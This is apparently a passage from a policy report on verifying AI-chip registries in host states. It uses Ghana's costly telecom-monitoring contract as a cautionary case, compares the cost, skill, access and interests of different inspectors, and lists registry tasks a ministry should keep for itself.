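A weak regulator can also hire a company to check what operators report. In the late 2010s, Ghana hired Kelni GVG to monitor phone traffic and compare it with the taxes that telecom operators declared. The fee was US$1,491,225 a month, according to Commsrisk's *Ghana Spends 84% of Inbound International Traffic Revenue on GVG Assurance Contract*, or about US$89.5 million over five years. This matches the usual description of an $89 million contract. GhanaWeb (2025) reports critics' figure of US$178 million, which is the same monthly fee over ten years.

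Accounts differ on whether this was good value. Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, then the communications minister, told parliament that better tax declarations had saved the country GH¢1.5 billion (about US$260 million) between February 2017 and August 2020. Even if Ghana had paid the full fee from December 2017, it would have spent about US$49 million by August 2020, so by her figure the savings were about five times the cost.

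The savings are doubtful, however. The minister had earlier argued that only monitoring could explain the rise in declared taxes, MyJoyOnline reported. She dated the contract from March 2017, but Commsrisk, a trade publication openly hostile to the deal, says Ghana signed it in December, after some of the claimed savings had occurred. Commsrisk also asked why the government had not prosecuted any operator if they had all been cheating. The think tank IMANI argued in Citi Newsroom that such systems had never improved Ghana's revenue collection in more than a decade of use.

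By October 2024, monitoring cost 84% of the revenue it was meant to protect, up from 28% at the start, according to MyJoyOnline. If the fee stayed the same, revenue must have fallen by two-thirds, from about US$5.3 million a month to US$1.8 million. A fall that large is plausible because callers were switching to internet apps and the government had scrapped the minimum charge on incoming international calls. In April 2025 a new minister announced that Ghana would not renew the contract and that the telecom regulator would take over the work after an audit of the platform. A court had also ordered the government and the contractor to delete phone users' personal data that they had obtained illegally.

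Ghana's earlier attempts show how agencies can obstruct each other. Commsrisk reported that in 2016 the tax authority renewed its contract with another monitoring company, Subah, and the telecom regulator immediately told operators to ignore Subah's requests for data. In a separate case, Ghana's Office of the Special Prosecutor has brought charges alleging that the tax authority paid another audit company GH¢18.6 million without evidence that the work had been done. The court has yet to rule on the charges.

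Because the number of chips is growing, a flat fee for a chip registry would cost less per chip each year, so the contract would look like better value even if the contractor did nothing. The ministry should instead pay for each completed inspection and publish the number of discrepancies that back-checks confirm. It should also give one agency the sole right to request data and let the contractor collect only what the registry needs. The contractor should be required to hand over the system and train the ministry's staff before the contract ends.

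### Who could do the independent checks

A host state has several possible inspectors, and none is best in every respect.

| Who checks | Cost to the host state | Skill | Access | Sovereignty | Whose interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host agency | Salaries and training | Low at first | Good under its own law | Full | The state's, including its wish for investment |
| Auditors paid by the operator | Almost none | Good | Easy, by invitation | Weak in practice | Mostly the operator's |
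| Auditors paid from a levy | Low, since operators fund it | Good if enough firms exist | Needs a legal right of entry | Full | The public's, if back-checks are real |
| BIS or auditors it accredits | Little or none | Good on export rules | Through US licence conditions and host consent | Limited | Mainly the US government's |
| Regional inspectorate | Shared, but high at first | Good once members pool staff | Needs a treaty | Shared | The members', including their rivalries |

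A ministry could use an audit that the operator pays for to find mistakes in the operator's records, but it shouldn't count the audit as an independent check. Such audits cost the state nothing, and a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputational concerns are stronger in markets with few auditors, but they add that recent American experience shows these concerns aren't enough without oversight.

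A levy can fix the payment problem at very little cost. In the invented country with 300,000 chips at eighteen companies, suppose each audit takes eight person-days, including preparation and a report, and an auditor costs US$1,000 a day. The audits then cost US$144,000 a year. Adding 20% for back-checks brings the total to about US$173,000, or 58 cents per chip. A levy of US$1 per chip per year would cover this and leave a margin for travel. An H100 that rents for US$2 an hour earns that amount in 30 minutes, so the levy is too small to give anyone a reason to hide chips.

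The levy should go into a separate fund that the investment ministry can't cut. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the central fund themselves, so the trial did not test whether companies would try to gain influence by threatening to withhold a levy. Collecting the levy with the import permit or the annual licence fee would make it harder to withhold.

BIS has the strongest legal authority over American chips, but it is short of staff and technology. The US administration has requested US$450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the gap. They suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters hired and paid those auditors, BIS would recreate Gujarat's old system. A host state could still benefit by hiring accredited auditors itself and paying them from the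 levy.

American inspectors may also know less about local people and companies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. An official from the same city would have had a better chance of noticing the deception. Because BIS enforces American rules, it also has little reason to care whether a site's chips match its power application.

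Nuclear safeguards offer two models for regional inspection. Under Euratom, which European states created by treaty in 1957, European Commission inspectors can enter civil nuclear sites in any member state. The Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC, founded in 1991, is smaller and simpler, and sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Each country has a reason to be thorough because it wants to be sure its neighbour is complying.

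Malaysia and Singapore could try something similar. Chips cross the border between them easily, and a joint inspectorate could check whether chips that left one country's registry appeared in the other's. But the two countries compete for data centres, so operators would worry about showing their data halls to a rival government's staff, and an inspector might be too harsh on the neighbour's companies. An agreement would probably take years. They could start by exchanging the serial numbers of chips that cross the border and inviting each other's officials to watch a few inspections.

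For most host states, the best arrangement for now is probably auditors paid from a levy, with back-checks by the ministry's own staff. This keeps control in the country, needs only a few skilled officials, and doesn't depend on another government's priorities.

### The case for relying on operators

There is a good argument for trusting large operators much more than this. A hyperscaler that made an extra US$10,000 on each of 1,000 diverted chips would gain US$10 million but risk its access to billions of dollars' worth of future hardware. It would also infuriate its shareholders, insurers and customers. The company already employs people to track its machines, and they are better at it than a new government office will be for years.

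Governments often rely on companies in this way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that airlines check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities, and suggests that computing providers could verify developers' notifications before large training runs. Boeing's recent record under close FAA supervision also somewhat supports this view.

A state-built system could easily be worse. Suppose inexperienced officials try to list all 300,000 chips themselves and copy 2% of the serial numbers wrongly. They would create 6,000 false discrepancies, and 50 chips that were really missing would be almost impossible to find among them. Officials may also claim that a system works when it barely does. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that the chairman of Liberia's telecom regulator said the agency was monitoring phone traffic, but industry sources doubted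 it had the technical capacity to do so comprehensively in real time. A registry that barely worked would cost money and give false reassurance.

These are strong reasons to let operators do the counting and record-keeping, but weaker reasons to leave that work unchecked. Concern for its reputation deters a company only from misconduct that someone might discover, so even a few independent inspections make the reputation argument much stronger. The UN board's brief itself warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

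Operators' fear of losing a US licence also protects the host state only where the two governments want the same thing. An operator has a strong reason not to send chips to a buyer on the US blacklist. It has much less reason to tell Malaysia promptly that it has moved 5,000 chips to an approved site in Thailand, or that a tenant is using more power than declared. The argument hardly applies to a small company with one data centre and little-known owners, which may be planning to close in two years anyway.

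### What the state should never delegate

A ministry can let operators and contractors scan labels, clean up data, host software and write the first explanation of a discrepancy. It should keep these tasks for itself:

- **Defining what companies must report.** Operators can comment on a draft, but the ministry decides what counts as an AI chip, when a chip has left the country and which fields are compulsory.
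- **Keeping the master copy.** At least two officials should be able to open and search it without help from any operator or supplier.
- **Choosing the sample and the auditor.** The ministry draws the serial numbers, assigns the auditors, controls their pay and can dismiss them.
- **Doing some of the back-checks.** Ministry staff have to see real machines regularly, or they will be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one.
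- **Deciding what happens next.** Only officials should accept an explanation, close a case or impose a penalty, and they should record their reasons.

A very small office could do this. Back-checking 60 chips at each of the eighteen companies means checking 1,080 chips a year. Two inspectors who together check 20 an hour would need 54 hours, or about seven working days, plus travel. The office would also need an analyst to look after the data and a lawyer, who could be part-time, to handle disputes.

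If a government can't yet spare even these people, it can still collect operators' lists. It should publish the totals as "declared by operators" until a state official has checked some of the machines.
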